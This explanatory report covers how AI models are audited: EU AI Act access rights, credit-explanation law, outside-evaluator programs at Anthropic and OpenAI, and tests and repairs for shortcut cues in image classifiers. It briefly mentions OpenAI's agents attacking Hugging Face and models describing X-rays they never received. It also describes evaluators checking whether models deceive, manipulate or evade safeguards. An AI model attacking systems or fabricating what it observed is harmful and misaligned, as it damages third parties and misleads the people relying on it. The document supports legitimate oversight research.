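Rotterdam chose to release its model. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, authorities will be able to demand much of the same material from developers of high-risk systems, including many used to decide on jobs, credit, education and public benefits. Shortly before the Act was published, *Unlocking the Black Box* (Pavlidis, 2024) described explainability as one of the principles behind the law but noted that the exact techniques were still undecided. The final text doesn't prescribe a technique either.

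Developers of high-risk systems must document the system's general logic, main design choices, training data and test results. They must also describe "the relevance of the different parameters". A ranked list of inputs, like Rotterdam's, might satisfy this requirement, but it doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers a particular person's score. Developers must also give the organizations that use the system enough information to interpret its output.

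These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

| Who | What they may see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale or in use | Documentation and the training, validation and test data | For high-risk systems |
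| The same authority | Source code | Only if necessary, and if tests based on the data and documentation were insufficient |
| Notified body, an approved outside assessor | The data and, as a last resort, the trained model with its parameters | Only where the Act involves such a body in approving the system |
| Authority that protects fundamental rights | Documentation, and the results of a test it can request if the documentation is insufficient | When it needs them to do its job |
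| European Commission | Documentation on general-purpose models, and the models themselves | To check compliance or investigate serious risks |

An ordinary market surveillance authority can therefore obtain the data before it can obtain the code, which suits an audit of reliance fairly well. An auditor would have found the copyright tag on the horse pictures in the data, for example. But an auditor needs the model's weights to calculate a heatmap, and the provision on further access mentions only source code. The authority's general powers over products might cover the weights, but developers could dispute that.

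Notified bodies have a clearer right to access the model, but they will examine few of the systems used to make decisions about people. Developers assess the compliance of their own systems in all the listed areas, except for some biometric systems, so no outsider has to examine a hiring model before an employer starts using it.

The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test a model through an interface or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to run the tests. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allows access beyond queries, including to source code, but doesn't require the Commission to establish which information a model relies on.

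### Duties to document and test

Many other rules require a company to keep records of a model or test it, but the records and tests don't reveal what the model relied on in any particular case. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission a bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. As the Rotterdam examples of parents and women showed, such a comparison can overstate or understate how much a model relies on the characteristic itself.

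American banking regulators went further in guidance they issued in 2011. They expected banks to have a model's assumptions challenged by qualified people independent of its developers. They also expected banks to check how small changes in the inputs affect the output, which is close to measuring reliance. If a supplier kept its code from a bank as a trade secret, the bank was to rely more on changing the inputs and on comparisons with other models. In April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with a revised version that excludes generative AI.

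The European Union Aviation Safety Agency separates explanations by audience in its guidance on machine learning, last reissued in 2024. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need enough detail to understand how a system produced its results. Pilots and air traffic controllers need less detail, but they need it in time to act. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications.

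California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators in those assessments. The act does not itself require an audit, and a developer can comply without identifying any of the information its model relies on.

### Duties to show which information was used

People affected by a decision have narrower rights than inspectors, but some of those rights bear more directly on which information a model relied on. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organization that made the decision to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision". People may struggle to use this right before December 2027 because, although Article 86 is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, it depends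 on that chapter's definition of high-risk systems.

The EU's data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision made solely by automated means. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check indicated that she couldn't pay. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the credit agency had actually used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it.

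The court suggested that a company could instead tell the person how much the result would have differed if her data had been different. This is the same kind of test that Lighthouse Reports ran, applied to one person. For example, the company might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. But the company would have to choose which changes to report, and it could mention her time at that address while leaving out an input that mattered more.

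The agency had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that trade secrets are not automatically exempt from disclosure. Companies must submit disputed information to a data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The right covers only automated decisions, but the court had ruled earlier, in C-634/21, that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it.

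In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered. Under the official commentary, lenders may choose these reasons in several ways, such as by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just qualified.

Suppose a lender's model awards an applicant 20 points for income, 10 for time in her job and 30 for her existing debts. People who only just qualified averaged 35, 18 and 32. She fell short by 15, 8 and 2 points, so the lender would list income and time in her job as its reasons for denying her credit. The calculation is simple with an additive model, but with an opaque one the lender first has to estimate each factor's contribution, and different methods can produce different reasons. The lender also doesn't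 have to explain how a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces this duty for many lenders, withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the duty to give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and its implementing regulation.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published detailed guidance with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. It distinguishes six kinds of explanation. A "rationale" explanation covers the reasons for a decision, while a "data" explanation covers which data was used and how. The others cover responsibility, fairness, safety and wider impact. The guidance is not legally binding, and the office has been reviewing it since Parliament changed the rules on automated decisions in 2025.

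Illinois requires employers that use AI to analyze video interviews to tell applicants beforehand how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it considers. Since January 2026, the state has also forbidden employers to use ZIP codes as a stand-in for characteristics such as race. That ban is hard to enforce without seeing which inputs a hiring model relies on.

From January 2027, California's privacy rules let people ask a business how automated technology used their information to make a significant decision about them, such as whether to offer a loan or a job. The business may leave out trade secrets. Unlike the EU ruling, the rules don't guarantee that an authority will examine what was withheld.

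### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The most extensive access to leading language models comes from voluntary agreements. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access comparable to an employee's. Both companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to independent outside assessment. The access they have granted so far differs considerably.

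| Evaluator | What it may examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal systems, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to and can withhold material |
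| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and error | Only this run in the first phase |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Internal tests of model behavior, for six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal activity of models, including during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

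Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have desks and company hardware. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

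Anthropic withholds the architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share the architecture when a risk assessment really requires it. The six evaluators also can't share their work with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. Casper and colleagues recommended confidentiality duties like these, but Anthropic doesn't consider them enough to share the architecture by default.

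The first results show that redactions can limit what readers can verify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

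An auditor with access can still reach a finding that the company would not have chosen. In May, before this arrangement began, METR (2026) used non-public material to review Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim.

OpenAI's program began later and is more restricted. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and model versions saved during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's part as reviewing how well OpenAI's tests detect behavior such as deception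 and manipulation.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article objects to come largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

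Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which show how the limits work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes that it doesn't fulfill Altman's promise.

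Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are a further difficulty. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

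Most of these agreements concern whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch them. None of the announced assessments is meant to establish which information a model uses when it judges an applicant or a patient. Goodfire's work on internal activity comes closest, but OpenAI receives its findings first.

Even auditors with generous access need enough time to use it. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the outside researchers investigating the attack spent only six days on site over three visits. Mother Jones reports that they had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

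## Testing a suspected cue and removing it

An intervention test alters one suspected cue and measures the change in the output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the padding in the airplane pictures. The full procedure, including repairs, has six steps:

1. List the cues the model could use, and mark each one as intended, tolerated or forbidden.
2. Write an intervention test for each cue.
3. Set a pass mark for each test.
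4. Run the tests.
5. If the model fails, repair it.
6. Run all the tests again, on data that nobody used for the repair.

Someone who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can choose one the model already meets, or decide that the sky was acceptable evidence after all.

### Which cues to allow

For an airplane classifier at an airport, the list might begin like this. The percentages are only examples, and the right ones depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

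| Cue | Status | Intervention test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings, tail and body | Intended | Paint out the airplane and fill the gap with background | The model still answers "airplane" in at most 2% of pictures |
| Sky | Tolerated | Replace sky with ground, and ground with sky | The answer changes in at most 5% of pictures |
| Padding and copyright tags | Forbidden | Replace the padding, and add or remove the tag | The answer changes in at most 1% of pictures |

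Using the sky as a cue is acceptable here because context can be good evidence. Suppose a camera records a blurred shape in the sky that looks as much like a bird as an airplane. If nine out of ten objects the camera records in the sky are airplanes, "airplane" is the better guess. At a nature reserve, the same guess would usually be wrong.

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Spawrious* that people use context too. They consider a background cue harmful when it alone can make the model name an object that isn't in the picture. By this standard, the classifier may be slightly more confident about an airplane in front of sky, but it must not call an empty sky an airplane. An airport also needs a limit on how often the classifier misses an airplane because there is no sky behind it.

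*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) notes that deciding what counts as intended evidence can take expert knowledge. For example, Delzer and Bender used 1,507 microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, which a model had to label as early-stage or growing. Growing follicles are usually larger, and a rule based only on size would label about 82% of the pictures correctly, but the proper criterion is the number of cell layers. Someone without training in the field might easily have listed size as intended evidence.

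### A fault that the list can miss

A model can use only permitted cues and still do harm if it predicts the wrong thing. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for a program of extra care. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic selection for the program, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

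The fault was in the target, the quantity that the developers had trained the algorithm to predict. They had used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on each Black patient than on an equally sick white patient, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated Black patients' need.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the algorithm's scores with a separate measure of health. A list of cues would not have revealed it, because past diagnoses, medicines and costs are all reasonable evidence of future costs. Altering race would not have changed the scores, because race wasn't an input. Comparing accuracy between groups would not have helped either if the auditor measured accuracy against cost, which the algorithm predicted about equally well for both groups.

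They estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also worked with the manufacturer to try a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%. Before listing any cues, an auditor should therefore write down what the target measures, what the model's users want to know, and who might lose from the difference between the two.

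### Average and worst-group accuracy

To see whether a model depends on the sky, an auditor can start by sorting the test pictures into groups according to both the right answer and the suspected cue. In this example, the airplane classifier has these results:

| Group | Pictures | Accuracy | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes in the sky | 900 | 98% | 882 |
| Airplanes on the ground | 100 | 40% | 40 |
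| Other pictures without sky | 900 | 97% | 873 |
| Other pictures with sky | 100 | 45% | 45 |
| All pictures | 2,000 | 92% | 1,840 |

The classifier's average accuracy is 92%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it does worst, is only 40%. The average is high because 90% of the pictures follow the usual pattern. At the airport described earlier, 20% of the airplane pictures and 60% of the others contained sky. If its accuracy in each group stayed the same, the classifier would be right about 59% of the time there.

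The number of pictures in a group limits how precisely accuracy can be measured for that group. With 100 pictures, a result of 40% is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 30% to 50%. Taking the lowest result from many small groups also makes a model look worse than it is. If a model's true accuracy were 85% in each of 20 groups of 25 pictures, the lowest result would typically be about 72% by chance. An auditor who sets a pass mark for worst-group accuracy therefore also has to decide how many pictures each group needs.

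The evidence now points strongly to the sky, but as with the horses at hurdles, the real cause could be something that usually appears with the cue. For example, vehicles may hide parts of the airplanes on the ground. To separate these explanations, the auditor can cut out the 100 airplanes on the ground and paste each into two new pictures, one with a different patch of ground and one with sky. Suppose the classifier recognizes 42 of them on the new ground and 90 in the sky. Cutting and pasting onto new ground made almost no difference, so the sky accounts for the gain of 48. If the classifier had recognized only 45 in the sky, its failures would be due mostly to the airplanes themselves, for example because parts of them were hidden.

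### Four ways to vary a cue

| Method | What it can isolate | What it cannot isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Background swap | The effect of the background on the same object | Which part of the background matters |
| Controlled groups | A drop in accuracy when a cue and the right answer no longer go together | A learned shortcut from ordinary difficulty with an unfamiliar combination |
| Generated pictures or edits | The effect of one change, if the generator changes nothing else | The cue from any side effects of the generator |
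| Data from a new site | Whether performance holds up there | Which of the many differences between sites caused a drop |

ImageNet-9, which Kai Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a set of pictures in nine broad categories for testing how much a model relies on backgrounds. The researchers cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. In one version, the background came from the same category, so a fish might appear on the background of another fish picture. In another, it came from a random category. Pasting leaves slightly unnatural edges in both versions, so the difference in a model's accuracy between them measures the effect of a background that matches the object's category. A comparison with the original photographs would have mixed that effect with the effect of pasting.

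The models the researchers tested could often guess an object's category from the background alone. The researchers also searched for misleading backgrounds, and for about 88% of the objects they found at least one that made a model answer incorrectly. Because they were deliberately looking for the worst case, this figure doesn't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

The earlier example of landbirds and waterbirds comes from a dataset called Waterbirds. Its creators pasted photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds, controlling how often each kind of bird appeared on each background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report that 240 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 5%, show a bird on the opposite background, and that the smallest of the four bird-and-background groups has 56 pictures.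 They trained the same kind of network on several versions of the dataset and measured its worst-group accuracy on both the usual test pictures and birds against plain gray.

| Training pictures | Usual backgrounds | Plain gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Plain gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

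The models trained on misleading backgrounds did well once the background was removed, so they had learned to recognize birds. Their score for a whole picture was close to the sum of their scores for the bird and the background, so a strong background score could outweigh the bird score.

The network in the last row was trained only on gray pictures, so it couldn't have learned to associate water with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on the usual backgrounds was 75.2%, about the same as the 73.8% of the network that saw this pattern in 95% of its training pictures. Presumably, unfamiliar scenery can confuse a network even when the network doesn't use it as a shortcut. A low score in one group therefore doesn't prove that a network relies on a shortcut. To test for one, the auditor also needs to change the background behind the same birds.

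Image generators can create such groups without cutting and pasting. Lynch and colleagues used one to make 152,064 pictures of four breeds of dog in six settings, such as beach, jungle and snow. In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in part of the training data were in the jungle, while all the bulldogs in the test were on mountains. In another, each pair of breeds appeared in only two settings during training, and the test swapped the settings between the pairs. On the hardest version, no training method they tried got the larger of their two standard networks above 70% accuracy.

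Generated pictures can have their own faults. To remove bad ones, the researchers had a second model caption the pictures and checked the captions for key words such as "dog". Checking for "dog" would not catch a corgi that the generator had drawn instead of a bulldog.

Sometimes an auditor can change the object itself instead of editing a picture of it. Surgeons mark skin with a violet dye, and researchers suspected that a skin cancer detector approved for sale in Europe was using these marks. They photographed skin before and after applying the dye, and comparing the model's outputs on the two sets of photographs confirmed that it relied partly on the marks.

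### X-ray models in new hospitals

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes how DeGrave and two colleagues audited models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several well-known published models were trained on positive and negative cases from different sources. One common combination took positive cases from a collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from scientific articles, and negative cases from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering on the films, therefore also separated the positive cases from the negative ones.

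The researchers trained models in the same way on this combination and on a second one, whose sources both came from one region. They tested each model on new X-rays from its own combination and on X-rays from the other. The scores are AUC, the measure used for the pneumonia models, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Training data | Test on the same sources | Test on the other sources |
|---|---|---|
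| Articles and one American hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Hospitals in one region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The researchers had expected the second combination to contain fewer shortcuts, but the drop was at least as large. Collecting cases from neighboring hospitals does not prevent the problem if one source supplies all the positive cases.

A drop at a new site can have other causes, and the researchers checked several. They trained nine other model designs, including some made specifically for COVID-19, and all showed the drop. Much simpler models showed it too, so the cause wasn't just a large network memorizing too much detail. The researchers also considered whether the disease looked different in the two collections. Articles tend to print X-rays with visible signs of COVID-19, while the second collection relied on laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. When the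 researchers counted a case as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, the drop remained.

Heatmaps helped identify the cues. Some highlighted the lungs, where signs of the disease appear, but others highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the published pictures, and the edges of the image. In a separate test, the researchers trained a generator to make positive X-rays look negative and negative ones look positive. It changed the side markers and the brightness at the borders as well as the lungs. The generator never used the audited models, so its changes show which cues were available in the data, not which ones those models relied on.

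DeGrave warns that shortcuts can still work at a new hospital, so good results there would not have ruled them out in these models. For instance, if two hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a model that responds to the patient's position could do well at both. To find out whether a model relies on position, an auditor has to change the position or compare patients in the same position.

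### Asking about a picture without showing it

A multimodal model accepts more than one kind of input, such as a photograph and a written question about it. The model can use the wording of the question or the answer choices as a shortcut. For example, it can guess the answer to "What color is the banana?" without the photograph. The simplest intervention test for this shortcut is to withhold the photograph.

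Researchers at Microsoft did this with medical questions in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) and found that leading models, including GPT-5, often still chose the right answer. *MIRAGE* (2026), from a group at Stanford, reports that leading models also described in detail pictures they had never received, including signs of disease. One model with no access to images ranked first on a standard set of questions about chest X-rays.

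When the researchers withheld the picture, the models scored much lower if they were told to guess without an image than if they were asked the question as if there were one. An auditor should therefore remove the picture without changing the wording, since changing the instructions would be a second intervention.

A high score without pictures is better evidence about the questions than about the model. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-choice questions right with the pictures and 65% without them. Guessing would give 25%, so text alone is enough for 40 of the 55 points above guessing. The model might still use every picture when it has one, just as a person who can guess the color of a banana may look at it anyway.

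To test whether a model uses the picture, the auditor can keep the question and swap the picture for one that has a different right answer, such as an X-ray of the other lung. A model that uses the picture will change its answer. If it keeps giving the old answer, it is relying on the text or on what it learned about that question in training.

### Repairing the model

The most direct repair is to change the data. A developer can delete every picture with a copyright tag and retrain the model, but Anders and colleagues point out that this also discards the useful evidence in those pictures. Adding the tag to pictures in every category keeps that evidence and stops the tag from helping to identify horses. The developer can also leave the pictures as they are and make the groups with the most errors count more during training, a method called Group DRO. This method needs strict limits on the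 size of the network's weights, because otherwise the network can memorize the few pictures in a small group and keep using its shortcut for everything else.

Another option is to suppress the artifact inside the trained model. Anders and colleagues call their version P-ClArC. At a chosen layer, the network represents a picture as a list of numbers, x. One way to find the direction of the tag, v, is to take pictures from one category and subtract the average list for those without the tag from the average list for those with it. The developer scales v to length 1 and inserts a step that replaces x with

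x − (v·x − v·z)v,

where z is the average list for pictures without the tag and v·x is the usual product of two lists (multiply matching entries and add the results). This sets the amount of "tag" in every picture to the same typical value.

Suppose a layer has two numbers, one for the horse's shape and one for the tag. A picture has x = (3, 5), and the average without the tag is z = (2, 1). If v is exactly (0, 1), the result is (3, 1), which removes the tag and leaves the shape unchanged. But if v was estimated from too few examples and is tilted to (0.6, 0.8), then v·x is 5.8 and v·z is 2. The step subtracts 3.8v from x, and the result is about (0.7, 2.0), which loses most of the evidence for the horse and keeps some of the tag. A related method, RR-ClArC, trains the network further while penalizing it for responding to changes along v, so it also depends on a good estimate of v.

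Last-layer retraining relies on the finding that networks often learn the proper features even when they favor a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only the network's final layer, which combines the features into an answer, on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from every group. In one of their tests, the top half of each picture contained an easy digit and the bottom half a harder item, such as a coat or a dress. When the digit matched the right answer in every training picture, the network got every picture wrong in its worst group of mismatched test pictures. Yet for several kinds of item, a new final layer could recover the right answer from the same features. This failed when the harder items were cars and trucks and the digit always matched, probably because the network had never learned to tell cars from trucks.

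The remaining repair generates counterexamples. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, call it Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). It works as follows:

1. For each training picture, an image generator looks for a small, realistic change that reverses the model's answer.
2. A teacher, who may be a human expert, judges whether the right answer has really changed.
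3. If it hasn't, the model has responded to a shortcut, and the edited picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The developer trains the model again on the enlarged data.

For example, the generator might change a model's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by darkening a watermark without changing the face. The teacher still labels the new picture "not smiling", so it becomes an example of an unsmiling person beside a dark watermark. Nobody has to suspect the watermark beforehand. The method can also add examples to a group that had none, which last-layer retraining cannot do.

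### How the repairs compare

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs in April 2026, under deliberately difficult conditions. Each collection except the follicles had only 800 training pictures and 200 for choosing between versions of the repaired model. In most cases, the smallest groups had eight pictures for training and two for choosing. In the versions they call symmetric, the shortcut matched the answer in 98% of pictures. In the asymmetric versions, it was rare in one category and present in half the pictures in the other. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test pictures for six of the nine versions, and the average for all nine.

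| Task and shortcut | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, with background brightness (symmetric) | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling, with a watermark (symmetric) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair, with sex (asymmetric) | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
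| Cancer in tissue, with the hospital's color tint (symmetric) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| The same (asymmetric) | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Stage of a follicle, with its size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Average of all nine | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 60.5% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average, 63.4%, but even that would be too low for most medical uses. The best method differed from task to task, and on one version of the cancer task, CFKD lowered performance on the worst group. The researchers inspected the generated tissue pictures and could not work out why.

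Some of the differences come from the setup. Bender helped develop CFKD, so this is not an independent test of it. The teacher was a second model, trained on data without the shortcut, rather than a human expert. A developer who had such a model would hardly need to repair the first one, so the comparison assumes that a human could judge the generated pictures about as well as the second model.

Last-layer retraining had only 32 pictures for most tasks. They came from the original training data, and the network usually labeled all of them correctly before the repair, leaving no errors to learn from. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using separate pictures for this step. On the follicle task, last-layer retraining had 372 pictures and did best on the worst-performing group. A developer with plenty of labeled examples could reasonably try it first, because it is quick and simple.

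Every method in the table except CFKD requires labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut. When Delzer and Bender used labels from SpRAy instead of the true ones, the results were generally worse, and for four of the nine versions they could not get usable labels.

Choosing the final model was also unreliable. With two pictures in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. P-ClArC has many settings, and some will get both pictures right by luck. For one version of the blond hair task, inserting the suppression step at layer 1 of the network scored best on the pictures set aside for this choice, but layer 6 did best on the large test set. The last step of the procedure therefore needs data that nobody used for the repair. If only a handful of pictures break the pattern, collecting more of them may help more than trying another method.

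### When one repair strengthens another shortcut

Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Suppose that, in the training data, a rule based on the sky would be right 90% of the time, a rule based on a copyright tag 88%, and the best rule the model can learn from wings 85%. A model that uses the most accurate rule will use the sky. The developer then adds pictures until half the airplanes and half the other pictures have sky. The sky rule now does no better than guessing, but if the new pictures carry tags in the same proportions as before, a model trained on the expanded data will use the tag. A developer who tests only for reliance on the sky would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

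*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, cites work by Zhiheng Li and colleagues in which reducing one shortcut increased dependence on others. Li's team used pictures of city cars and country cars in which both the background and an object beside the car correlated with the right answer.

The nine versions in Delzer and Bender's comparison each had only one planned shortcut, so their results can't show whether the repairs have this side effect. Some also had unplanned shortcuts. In one version of the cancer task, a black bar covered part of a few pictures, all of healthy tissue. In the blond hair task, SpRAy grouped people by the color of the background behind them, probably because background color happened to correlate with hair color in that small selection. The researchers had no labels for these cues and could not check whether the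 repaired models relied on them more.

Balancing groups also becomes harder with each additional shortcut. If 5% of pictures break the link with the sky and, independently, 5% break the link with the tag, only 0.25% break both. Bender and colleagues claim that CFKD works better with several shortcuts because it creates the missing pictures, though the teacher then has to judge more kinds of change.

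After repairing one fault, a developer should therefore repeat every test on the list, including those the model already passed. In the example, repeating the tag test would catch the new problem, provided the tag was on the list.

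## Finding cues that nobody suspected

The copyright tag on the horse pictures went unnoticed for almost a decade, so nobody would have put it on a list of cues to test. To find such a cue, an auditor has to start from the model and look for whatever affects its answers. She can examine one input at a time with an attribution method, such as the relevance propagation that exposed the tag, or search a whole category at once. She still needs an intervention test to confirm anything she finds.

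### Hiding parts of a picture

Occlusion is the simplest attribution method, and it doesn't require access to the model's weights. The auditor covers one part of a picture with a gray square, records how far the model's score falls, and repeats this for every other part. A grid of 10 by 10 squares takes 101 queries, including one for the uncovered picture, and the 100 differences make up an attribution map.

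Occlusion can miss a cue that appears twice. If there is sky on both sides of an airplane, covering just one side may not change the score because the other is enough. The gray square can also act as a cue. The older airplane classifier responded to smooth backgrounds, so a smooth gray square over some trees might have raised its airplane score. Repeating the test with squares of different sizes and with blur or noise instead of gray makes both problems easier to notice.

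### Following the slope

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each pixel. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the pixels, so this is much faster than occlusion. But a slope describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a classifier's airplane score rises steadily from 0 to 0.7 as sky fills the first 20% of the picture, and then stays at 0.7. In a picture that is half sky, the slope is zero, even though removing all the sky would reduce the score to 0.

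Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope over a gradual change from a baseline, such as a black picture, to the real one. For input j,

attribution = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × the average slope between b and x,

where x is the real input and b is the baseline. In the example, the score rises by 0.7 while the share of sky rises from 0 to 0.5, so the average slope is 1.4. Multiplying it by 0.5 gives an attribution of 0.7. The choice of baseline affects the result. If the baseline is black, xⱼ − bⱼ is zero for every black pixel, so a black watermark gets no attribution even if the model depends on it.

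Other gradient methods are mostly designed to produce clearer maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of a picture. Grad-CAM uses slopes at a late layer of the network, which gives a coarse map of regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps are often sharp and easy to recognize.

### Sharing credit between cues

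Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here they divide the score among the cues. A cue's Shapley value is how much it raises the score when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the cues one at a time.

Suppose an airplane classifier scores an image 0.7 if it shows only sky, 0.3 if it shows only an airplane, 0.9 if it shows both, and 0 if it shows neither.

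| Order | Sky adds | Airplane adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sky first | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Airplane first | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to the full score of 0.9. The sky's value differs slightly from the model's reliance on the sky in this picture, which is 0.6 because removing the sky lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3.

The difference between a cue's Shapley value and the effect of removing it can be much larger. Suppose another classifier gives a score of 0.4 with neither the sky nor the airplane, 0 with only the sky, 0.4 with only the airplane, and 0.8 with both. Adding the sky first lowers the score by 0.4 and adding it second raises the score by 0.4, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is zero. But removing the sky from the full picture lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4.

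Computing exact values soon becomes impractical as the number of cues grows, so SHAP, a popular software package, estimates them from samples. In one set of experiments, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 500 sampled combinations and filled in the missing inputs from 100 other examples.

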